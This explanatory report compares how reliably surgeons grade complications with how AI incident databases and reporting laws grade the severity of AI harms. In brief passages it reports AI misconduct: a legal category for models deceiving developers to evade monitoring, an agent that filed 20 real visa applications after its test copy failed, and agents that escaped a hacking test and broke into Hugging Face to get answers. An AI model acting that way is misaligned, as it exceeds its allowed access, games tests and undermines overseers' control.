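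The pancreatic study shows this best, because the same people graded both written cases and their own patients. On a two-level scale, they agreed on 68% of the written cases and 84% of the patients. The written cases were deliberately complex, while many of the patients, who were chosen at random, had recovered without trouble. For 27% of the patients, all four raters found no complication. When Hendriks and colleagues removed those patients, agreement fell from 84% to 75%. They suggest that shared training may explain some of the remaining gap, since colleagues at one hospital learn to read the definitions the same way.

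Agreement also rises when there are fewer grades to choose from. The liver surgeons' kappa rose from 0.75 to 0.84 when they only had to separate grade IIIb and above from milder grades. In Montreal, merging IIIa with IIIb and IVa with IVb raised agreement from 75% to 80%. Weighting kappa by the size of each disagreement has a similar effect, because most disagreements are between neighbouring grades. A Turkish comparison of two scales on 270 kidney-stone operations in children found a plain kappa of 0.41 between the scales and a weighted kappa of about 0.82. That study compared scales rather than graders, but weighting could raise kappa just as much in a test of graders.

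An overall kappa can also hide a grade that nobody applies consistently. The liver study gives a figure for each grade:

| Grade | Letters | Kappa between the two surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | 11 | 1.00 |
| I | 8 | 0.87 |
| II | 8 | 0.68 |
| IIIa | 8 | 0.72 |
| IIIb | 8 | 0.66 |
| IVa | 8 | 0.41 |
| IVb | 6 | 0.48 |
| V (death) | 8 | 0.93 |

The surgeons agreed almost completely about death and only moderately about the two intensive-care grades. A letter may mention a ventilator or a failing kidney without making clear whether the organ failed, or how many did. These figures are rough. If each surgeon put eight of the 65 letters in grade IVa and they matched on four, kappa for that grade would be 0.43, and one more match would raise it to 0.57. Warmer and colleagues also chose the letters to give each grade about equal weight. Only 17 of the 650 patients in their study were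 in grade IV, so a random sample of 65 would have contained one or two, too few to test agreement on those grades.

When a problem is rare, kappa can be low even if observers seldom disagree about it. *Measuring outcomes after major abdominal surgery during hospitalization* tested a checklist that records which types of problem a patient has. Observers agreed on blood-related problems in 95.4% of assessments, but kappa was 0.38. They agreed less often on digestive problems, at 87.5%, yet kappa was 0.75. On the first day after surgery, observers agreed on blood-related problems in 80% of assessments, but kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance.

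The evidence on training is mixed. Hip surgeons reached 86% agreement after in-person training on an adapted version of the scale, which defined organ failure in terms suited to their specialty. Hidalgo and colleagues think this preparation helped, and that their own results suffered because the survey software did not show the whole rubric at once. But the hip surgeons had also removed the subdivisions of grades III and IV, which would have raised agreement even without the training. Dutch pancreatic surgeons held meetings to train the people who entered their data, but agreement on sample cases stayed poor even with the exact definitions on display.

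Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In Poland, 71% of trainees and 66% of urologists agreed on the grades. The Montreal trainees agreed with one another more often than the specialists did (82% against 69%). Neither difference was statistically significant. The trainees usually prepare the cases for the hospital's quality meetings, so they may have had more practice with the scale.

If experts with the definitions in front of them still disagree, the definitions are probably at fault. In pancreatic surgery, the boundary between grades A and B for a leak depends on a "clinically relevant change of management", which the definition does not explain. One surgeon gave a case a C because it "felt more like a type C complication", while colleagues all gave it a B. The definition of bleeding combines severity with how soon the bleeding began. Almost every rater agreed on a C for an early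 bleed with severe consequences, but under the definition it was a B.

Some grade definitions fit one specialty better than another. Children often need a general anaesthetic for a procedure that an adult would have under a local one, which raises the grade from IIIa to IIIb even though the complication is no worse. When 59 European surgeons graded children's cases with both the original scale and a version adapted for children, kappa was 0.69 for the original and 0.74 for the adapted one. In neck surgery, procedures done outside the operating theatre are difficult to grade. Bajwa, Carruthers and colleagues (2020) planned for this in *Determining the effectiveness of fibrin sealants in reducing complications* by listing common complications with their grades in advance. A collection of blood that a doctor can draw off with a simple needle is grade I on their list, but IIIa if the doctor needs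 imaging to guide the needle.

The veterinary study *Comparison of two postoperative complication grading systems* used two scales to grade the same 76 case scenarios from operations on dogs. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.62 for an adapted Clavien-Dindo scale and 0.85 for the Cook classification. Because the cases were identical, the difference must come from the scales or from how familiar the graders were with each.

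### Agreeing that there was an event to grade

Surgeons have to agree that a patient had a complication before they can agree on its grade, and they usually do when asked only whether there was one. The observers who used the checklist after abdominal surgery agreed on whether the patient had any problem in 97.7% of 263 assessments (kappa 0.91). The two liver surgeons agreed on every letter that described no complication. The two ClassIntra teams found events in 333 and 324 of the 755 operations, and their high kappa suggests that these were mostly the same operations.

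Surgeons agree much less on whether a problem belongs on the scale. Members of the European Association of Urology's committees graded 35 written cases. The organisers had included some mishaps during the operation to see who would notice that the scale did not apply. Depending on the case, between 28% and 67% of raters noticed this, and kappa for whether the scale applied was 0.15. Agreement on the grade reached 80% in only nine of the 35 cases.

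Graders also differ in how they count complications when one patient has several. Some of the ear, nose and throat specialists entered a single wound infection twice, once as a surgical complication and once as a medical one, which raised the patient's total score. Others disagreed about late treatment. One patient's brow was paralysed the day after a facelift, and a surgeon scheduled an operation to lift it a year later. Some graders left that operation out because it fell more than 30 days after the facelift, although Hidalgo and colleagues had meant them to include it. Graders also differed over whether hearing loss or a weak tongue counts as organ failure. The six people who graded one such case split evenly over whether the patient's score was above the threshold for a high score.

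A single kappa for the whole task combines disagreements about which events to include with disagreements about severity. Editors of AI incident databases would face the same difficulty, since the OECD and the AI Incident Database already differ on whether a near miss is an incident. A test of an AI scale would need to measure separately whether graders include the same events and whether they agree on the grades of events they all include.

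### Language models as graders

Warmer and colleagues also gave the liver letters to six language models, with the grade definitions but no worked examples. Four were open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. They graded all 650 letters and matched the first surgeon's grade on 75% to 78% of them. On the 65 letters that both surgeons had graded, kappa between each model and the first surgeon ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 between the two surgeons.

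The models were no longer behind the surgeons when the task was only to separate major complications from the rest. Their kappas were 0.82 to 0.88, close to the surgeons' 0.84. Across all 650 letters, they found about nine in ten of the complications the surgeon had graded as major, but roughly a quarter of the letters they called major were minor by the surgeon's grade.

Privacy and cost limited the test of two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to 50 anonymised letters. On those letters, both matched the surgeon's exact grade 78% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for the open-weight models. On the two-level task, GPT-5.1 was right on 98% and Gemini 3 Pro on 94%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

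Like the surgeons, the models had the most trouble with the intensive-care grades. One open-weight model's kappa was close to zero for both grades. In 41 letters, at least one model's grade was three or more away from the surgeon's. Ten of these letters described a long stay in intensive care for monitoring without further treatment, much like the case that divided the Montreal urologists. In seven, the grade depended on whether a later procedure treated a complication or was a normal part of the patient's cancer care. Using the models' most common grade cut the number of letters with such errors from 41 to 14, but raised overall accuracy by only a point or two.

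Language models also graded written cases more accurately than real letters. Warmer's team cite an earlier test in which models correctly graded 30 of 31 scenarios from the medical literature. Real letters are longer and messier, and for one open-weight model the odds of a correct grade fell by 17% with every extra 1,000 characters.

These scores use the first surgeon's grades as the correct answers, but the second surgeon often disagreed with them, so some of the models' apparent errors may be grades another surgeon would have chosen. Warmer and colleagues propose that a model should suggest a grade, which the doctor can accept or change. This would save time, but the doctor would no longer be grading independently, so a hospital could not use those grades to measure how well doctors and models agree.

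### What an AI scale could fairly be held to

Surgeons share a medical training and have used the current scale for more than twenty years, yet their kappas for the full set of grades mostly fall between 0.45 and 0.75. The same range is a fair standard for an AI scale with a similar number of levels. Its graders should reach the upper half, about 0.6 or more, once they have worked through examples together. The liver study is the closest comparison because its surgeons also graded from one written account, without test results or scans. A news story about an AI incident usually leaves out more than a discharge letter does, so 0.75 would be a very good result.

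Graders should agree more on a split between serious and not serious. The liver surgeons' 0.84 makes 0.8 a reasonable target for any threshold that decides whether a company has to report an incident, and Hidalgo and colleagues use 0.80 as the start of satisfactory reliability. Two levels won't be enough if the boundary between them is vague, as the pancreatic surgeons' 68% on written cases shows.

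Demanding much more than 0.87 would be unfair, because people do not agree perfectly even with themselves. When the hip surgeons graded the same cases twice, they repeated their own grade 89% of the time. Some participants in the survey by Slankamenac and colleagues also rated the severity of the same 30 complications twice. The intraclass correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.87 for physicians, 0.83 for nurses and 0.71 for patients.

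Agreement on a grade for deaths should come close to the liver surgeons' 0.93 if graders only have to establish that somebody died. But they may also have to decide whether an AI system led to the death, as with a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The liver surgeons did not have to answer that question.

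## What AI incident databases record about severity

The main public sources of graded AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The first three collect the incidents. The MIT tracker uses language models to grade the severity of the AIID's incidents, in more detail than the other three sources do. When the tracker's researchers had two people grade ten incidents on its scale, their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.31.

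### Who collects the incidents

Members of the public supply most of the AI Incident Database's material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors usually come across a story and send it in, though a few run keyword searches. Human editors then filter the submissions and group reports of the same event. The database held 1,460 incidents when that paper was written, and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Outside groups assign the severity grades attached to these incidents.

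The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository covers public disputes about algorithms as well as harmful events. Like the AIID, it has a small team outside government and relies on published reports. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) used its records to sort harms by type, and tested the categories with experts and crowdsourced annotators. A later, separate paper, *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), used people's annotations of selected AIAAIC incidents to place the harms on an ordered scale of severity.

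The OECD's monitor uses news articles instead of submitted reports. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards unrelated news, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, and if the labels differ, the event takes the most common one. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

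These totals include many duplicates, because articles about the same incident can become separate events if they are published more than four days apart. They also include trend stories that describe no particular event. Mengesha's team searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. Removing duplicates and trend stories left three individual cases.

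Users can filter the monitor by outcomes such as death, physical injury or psychological harm, which gives a rough idea of severity. The incident and hazard labels only separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened.

The three collections overlap but differ greatly in size. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

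### The OECD's tiers

The OECD's definitions include a severity scale. Perset and Aranda rank "serious AI incidents" above ordinary ones and "AI disasters" above both. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Hazards have only two tiers, ordinary and serious.

Death is the scale's one clear criterion, since any death that an AI system led to makes an incident serious. Disruption of critical infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible", and graders can at least check whether it was irreversible. For the other harms, the definition of a serious incident only repeats the word "serious", so two graders who disagree about whether a leak of medical records was a serious breach of rights cannot use it to settle the question.

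The top tier depends on the victims' resources as well as on the event. A failed payment system might overwhelm a small island but not a large city. This is defensible because people who cannot cope are worse off, but graders then need to know about the place as well as the AI system. The middle tier covers everything from one death to hundreds, as long as the community still functions.

Perset and Aranda wrote these definitions so that countries could adapt them. That flexibility makes them less suitable for a database, because the same grade may mean different things in different countries.

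### CSET's five grades, and why the next version dropped them

The first severity grades in the AI Incident Database (AIID) came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2021 CSET created a taxonomy with a field for the overall severity of harm and applied it to 100 incidents. The table gives paraphrased definitions from the AIID's *CSETv0* page and the number of incidents in each grade.

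| Grade | Harm that occurred or nearly occurred | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily put right | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on money, property, society, politics or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured, or significant disruption to a region or country | 6 |
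| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption to a country or the world | At most 1 |
| Unclear or unknown | | 16 |

The page lists only the five most common values. These account for 99 of the 100 incidents, so at most one incident was critical.

On CSET's severity scale, "moderate" harm meant that "humans were injured (but not killed) or nearly injured". "Severe" harm meant that a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A car killing a pedestrian and a car just missing one could therefore both be graded severe. CSET also had a separate field for near misses, which could have been used to distinguish the two cases. In that field, annotators recorded 41 incidents with harm and 15 near misses, but the other 44 were unclear.

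Another field recorded whether anyone had died. Eight incidents involved a death, but at most seven were graded severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident must have had a lower grade or none, even though the definition of "moderate" excludes deaths. The annotators may have doubted that the AI system caused the death, or they may have made a mistake. Two people classified every incident independently, and CSET added peer review and random quality checks. The page gives the final labels but not how often the two annotators agreed.

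The wording also leaves room for disagreement at the top of the scale. When an AI system disrupts a whole country's finances, the incident is severe if the disruption was "significant" and critical if it was "serious", but in ordinary use those words mean much the same thing.

CSET's second taxonomy has no severity field. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) left severity and spread (how many people a harm reaches) to future versions. They said research was continuing into how to measure both, especially for harm that can't be observed directly. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* cover sector, the system's autonomy and the basis of any discrimination, among other things, but not severity. CSET's later report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the database to study how harms come about.

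Hoffmann and Frase's experience with the first 100 incidents helps explain why severity was hard to grade. They divide harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, such as distress or a loss of trust. Annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this only disappointed the fans, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress. Graders are unlikely to agree on severity when they disagree about whether any harm occurred.

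The second taxonomy handled near misses better. Hoffmann and Frase imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, the incident is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an "issue", because the same fault could hurt someone later. CSET did not separate actual from potential intangible harm in this way, partly because the reports rarely had enough detail.

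### How the MIT tracker grades incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker grades the severity of harms in about 1,600 AIID incidents, using types of harm adapted from CSET's. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method as it stood in April 2025. The tracker sent Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's model, two separate requests for each incident. The first had the model read the reports, summarise the incident, list the harms and assign categories of risk. The second had it grade the severity of each harm from that structured list, without access to the original reports.

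Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the news stories had contributed to wrong classifications. An article's indignant tone could presumably raise a grade even when the facts were mild. With the steps separated, though, any fact the model leaves out of its list cannot affect the grade. The tracker also stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader can trace where a grade came from.

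In 2025 the scale covered ten types of harm. Five were tangible: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five were toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, breaches of human or civil rights, harm to democracy, and loss of privacy. The current version, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 types, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The company Arcola AI built and runs the current pipeline.

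Each type of harm has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative earlier described the scale as adding "quantifiable criteria" to CSET's types. Such criteria work best for harms that can be counted, such as injuries or money lost. Mylius found that the model disagreed with human graders more often on qualitative types of harm than on quantitative ones.

Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing across types of harm, so a 4 for financial loss need not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. But one preset chart in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker sorts incidents by their highest rating in any type, and another selects every incident with a severe or catastrophic rating. Both charts count an incident with a 4 for toxic content the same as one with a 4 for physical harm.

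The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being graded, so a grade of 1 for privacy may mean that there was a trivial leak, that there was no leak, or that the journalist never asked about one. The tracker leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it grades incidents one at a time.

The data behind the charts are more detailed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 copy of the data with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three ratings for each of ten types of harm: direct harm, indirect harm that follows from it, and harm that the model inferred from the description. That is 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all.

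Giudici and colleagues used these ratings to suggest which types of harm deserve a closer look. They measured concentration, or how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels, and environmental harm scored among the highest. Concentration is high when nearly every incident is at the same level, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page, which covers an undated version of the data, shows only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible. The high score may therefore reflect how little environmental harm the tracker has recorded, rather than how bad it is.

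### How well people and models agree on severity

The first evidence on the tracker's accuracy came from informal spot checks, which Mylius reported in April 2025. They suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-level scale, where two points separate negligible from the middle level. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

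The tracker's website now makes a stronger claim, that the pipeline agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It refers to an article that is still forthcoming. The website's overview page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. The published evidence is a pilot, reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

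For the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents. They used the same instructions as the models and no outside information. The sample had one incident from each of the tracker's seven domains of risk, plus a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers graded ten types of harm per incident, which gave 100 pairs of grades. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

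This appears to be the first published kappa for human severity grades of AI incidents, and it is poor by surgical standards. Surgeons' kappas for a full set of grades mostly fall between 0.45 and 0.75, usually without weighting, which tends to raise kappa. The comparison is a little harsh because most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so most of the 100 grades were probably negligible, which tends to lower kappa. The grades also come from only ten incidents, so one confusing report could have affected ten of them. A larger study could easily produce a kappa of 0.2 or 0.5.

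After grading separately, the reviewers discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The researchers then compared eight language models' grades with that consensus. Several models matched or beat the agreement score of 0.31 on severity with no changes to their instructions, and the claim of human-level agreement is based on this result.

That is a low standard, and the comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against the consensus but measures the reviewers against each other. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 20 of 100 grades, and the consensus adopts each reviewer's grade in half of those cases. The reviewers match each other on 80 grades, but each matches the consensus on 90. A model that matches the consensus on 85 will exceed the "human" figure of 80 and still be less accurate than either reviewer. Comparing each reviewer with the consensus would favour the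 reviewers, because they wrote it. A third person who took no part in the discussion would give a better comparison.

In the pilot, models differed widely in how often they repeated their own grades. Averaged over all the judgements in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in 94% of repeated runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 69%. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the human figure for severity. With ten incidents, a model can do well partly by luck. Newer models may well be better graders, but the pilot's consensus is too small and uncertain to show it.

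The researchers also asked which risk tier each system would have under the European Union's AI Act. The tier depends on the type of system, not on how bad an event was. The reviewers agreed better on it, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, but four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers rewrote the instructions until Opus 4.6 reached the human level. They tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. They plan to keep a separate set of incidents for future checks.

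Raters agree even less when they have no definitions. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers anticipate harm, seven raters judged 895 harms that might result from AI applications. Each harm went to three raters, who said how strongly they agreed with the statement "this harm is severe". The average weighted kappa was 0.09. These were imagined harms rather than incidents, but the result suggests that graders share almost no understanding of "severe" when it is left undefined.

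### Agreement on other judgements

Researchers agree less on severity than on most other things they code from incident reports. Two members of Jiao's team independently coded the incidents involving children, and the team measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it, such as malicious use or weak oversight. The coders could flag a plausible worst case when a report left it unclear whether harm had happened, and kappa for those flags was 0.58.

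The worst-case flag is the closest of these judgements to a severity grade for a near miss, and it had the lowest agreement. It was only a yes-or-no choice, and graders would have more ways to differ if they had to rate how bad the worst case would have been on a scale.

Mengesha and colleagues tested whether people and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on which AIID incidents fit a precise question, such as whether a self-driving vehicle had caused injury or damage. Three people assessed incidents for that question, and four assessed incidents for a question about chatbots and self-harm. Average kappa between people was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for the chatbot question. Average kappa between the model and the people was 0.69 and 0.81, respectively.

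The model did less well when the researchers looked only at whether the harmful event had occurred, which a severity grader has to judge correctly first. For vehicles, its average kappa with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. Mengesha's team treat their test as a basic check because it had so few raters. One perfect score also made them suspect that a rater had seen the model's labels. The raters recorded severity too, but the paper reports no kappa for it.

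In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed on 97% of records for both "incident investigation" and "conflict of interest protections", but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 for the first label and 0.17 for the second. Ten records received the conflict-of-interest label from at least one annotator, and only one received it from both. Similarly, raters using a severity scale could agree on most records but rarely agree on which ones belong in a seldom-used top grade.

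Agreement can be much better when graders have good records and settle their rules in advance. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) studied 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two raters tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases, discussed their differences and revised it. When the researchers later had 31 cases labelled a second time, kappa was 0.89. The raters were choosing among four causes, such as an infrastructure failure or an operational mistake, which is simpler than grading harm.

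| Source | Judgement | Cases | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten types of harm | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| *Farsight* | Severity of imagined harms | 895 harms | Average weighted kappa 0.09 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
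| Jiao and colleagues | Plausible worst case | 150 incidents | Kappa 0.58 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident fits a question | Samples for two questions | Average kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Cause of a technical failure | 31 incidents | Kappa 0.89 |

### What the records leave out

Better definitions would help, but some of the disagreement comes from the records themselves. Before an incident reaches a database, somebody must notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, keep a record and tell a person who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues think a shocking chatbot reply in the United States is likely to be reported. They think this is unlikely for a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. Hoffmann and Frase found in March 2023 that more than 99% of the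 AIID's reports were in English.

A chart of severity grades partly reflects what journalists find interesting. The MIT tracker has recorded fewer negligible grades for toxic and malicious content each year for seven years. Such content may have become more harmful, or newspapers may have stopped covering mild cases. Even perfectly consistent graders could not tell which explanation is right, because they don't see unreported incidents.

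The reports that do reach a database often lack the facts needed to grade severity. CSET's annotators could not determine severity for 16 of their 100 incidents. Jiao's team could not assign a category of harm to an individual child in 112 of 1,331 incidents, although they had selected incidents for having enough detail to code. Paeth and colleagues regard some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm as unavoidable. Without an "unknown" option, graders have to guess, and their guesses will differ. A rule that counts missing information as no harm makes grades more consistent, but it can also make poorly documented incidents look milder than they were.

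Outcomes can change after the first report. A surgeon can see at a follow-up appointment whether a patient recovered, but incident databases have no equivalent. The AIID's editors depend on a journalist returning to the story and on somebody submitting the new article, which may appear months or years later. In the OECD's monitor, the later article may become a separate event. If a person injured by a delivery robot dies three weeks later, the original record may still describe an injury. A record may also still list an AI system as the cause of harm after a court or an investigation finds that it was not to blame.

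The databases also don't count how often AI systems are used. Surgeons know how many operations they performed, so they can calculate the share of patients who had a severe complication. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many people used them or how many decisions they made. Self-driving vehicles are an exception, because American law requires reports of certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so crashes per mile fell by about 40%.

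A count of severe incidents is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is without figures on how many people use it. A chatbot with ten severe incidents and 500 million users may be much safer than a specialist tool with two severe incidents and a thousand users. Using the share of a product's incidents that are severe doesn't solve this problem, because mild incidents are the most likely to be missing from the database.

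Finally, the severity scales differ in how they treat near misses. CSET's first taxonomy counted harm that nearly occurred, so a grader could have rated the failed attack on the open-source project that AISI reported as moderate or even severe. On the MIT scale, the attack's direct harm would be negligible. The OECD's tiers for incidents don't cover it because it is a hazard.

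## Where reporting laws set the threshold of seriousness

A law that requires companies to report serious AI incidents sorts them into two levels of severity, reportable and not reportable, so its reliability depends on a single boundary. Surgeons agree more closely on two levels than on a full set of grades, but they can still disagree when the boundary is vague. Disagreement matters more under a law than in a database, because an incident that two editors grade differently is still recorded, while the regulator may never learn of one that a company places just below the legal threshold. The company usually decides first, and it has an interest in the lower grade.

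### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

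Death is the only clear criterion, as in the OECD's definition. Three of the four items rely on the word "serious", and the item on fundamental rights has no severity threshold. Read literally, it covers both one unlawful loan refusal and a system that discriminates against thousands of applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised these terms as undefined or vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how anyone can assess the threshold uniformly.

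In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aims to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible. This helps with vocabulary but doesn't set a threshold of seriousness, because the OECD also left open how to assess it.

The Act requires two groups of companies to report. One group, providers of high-risk AI systems, reports to authorities in the country where the incident occurred. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, allows them 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73's start date was 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73*, an online copy of the law from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. But a few days before that date, an amending regulation, reproduced in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations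 for high-risk systems, so this duty probably has little practical effect yet.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

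Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has four deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
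| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A severity scale based on these deadlines would rank a hacked server above a patient's death. The deadlines make more sense as measures of urgency, since a regulator may be able to limit an attack that is still under way.

Cybersecurity breaches are on the code's list but not the Act's, and the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict. A company does not have to report near misses separately. It mentions them only as background when reporting a serious incident they may be connected to.

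The code handles changing outcomes better than the incident databases do. Companies must update their report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it, so the record should change if an injured person later dies.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four require actual harm: a loss of control that results in death or injury, a theft of model weights that results in death or injury, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

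The fourth kind covers deception by the model and doesn't require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

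SB 53 is in force. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, use the same definition but allow only 72 hours to report.

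Legislators considered wider thresholds. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that California narrowed its duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm. New York has since adopted California's definition.

No federal law clearly requires AI developers to report such incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anybody outside the company is affected. Near misses form a separate class. In Hoefer's example of a likely control incident, an Anthropic model was supposed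 to practise on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. These filings would not count under California's harm-based categories.

A law can also require reports regardless of severity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires companies to report any "illegal content" to the government. Graders would still have to agree on what is illegal, but not on how severe it is.

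### How financial firms count

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers failures of computer systems at banks and other financial firms. It uses several measurable thresholds, which Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, summarise:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- two or more EU countries affected
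- a financial impact above €100,000

DORA's thresholds are much lower than those in California's SB 53 and easier to check than the word "serious". Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall far below both of SB 53's thresholds, but at a financial firm with 50,000 users it would exceed DORA's 10% threshold.

At a firm with five million users, though, the same breach would meet neither of DORA's thresholds for people affected. The percentage measures how badly a firm's service failed, which matters to a financial regulator, but the harm to the 10,000 people is the same whatever the firm's size. If an AI law copied the percentage, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could harm a great many people without reaching 10%.

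DORA also requires firms to add together incidents with the same root cause. Suppose one software fault causes three outages that cost €40,000 each. None of them passes the financial threshold alone, but their combined cost of €120,000 does. SB 53 has no such rule. The EU's code of practice lets companies put several similar incidents in one report, but only if each is already serious, so combining them doesn't bring any more incidents above the threshold.

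### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off some safety filters for the test. Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

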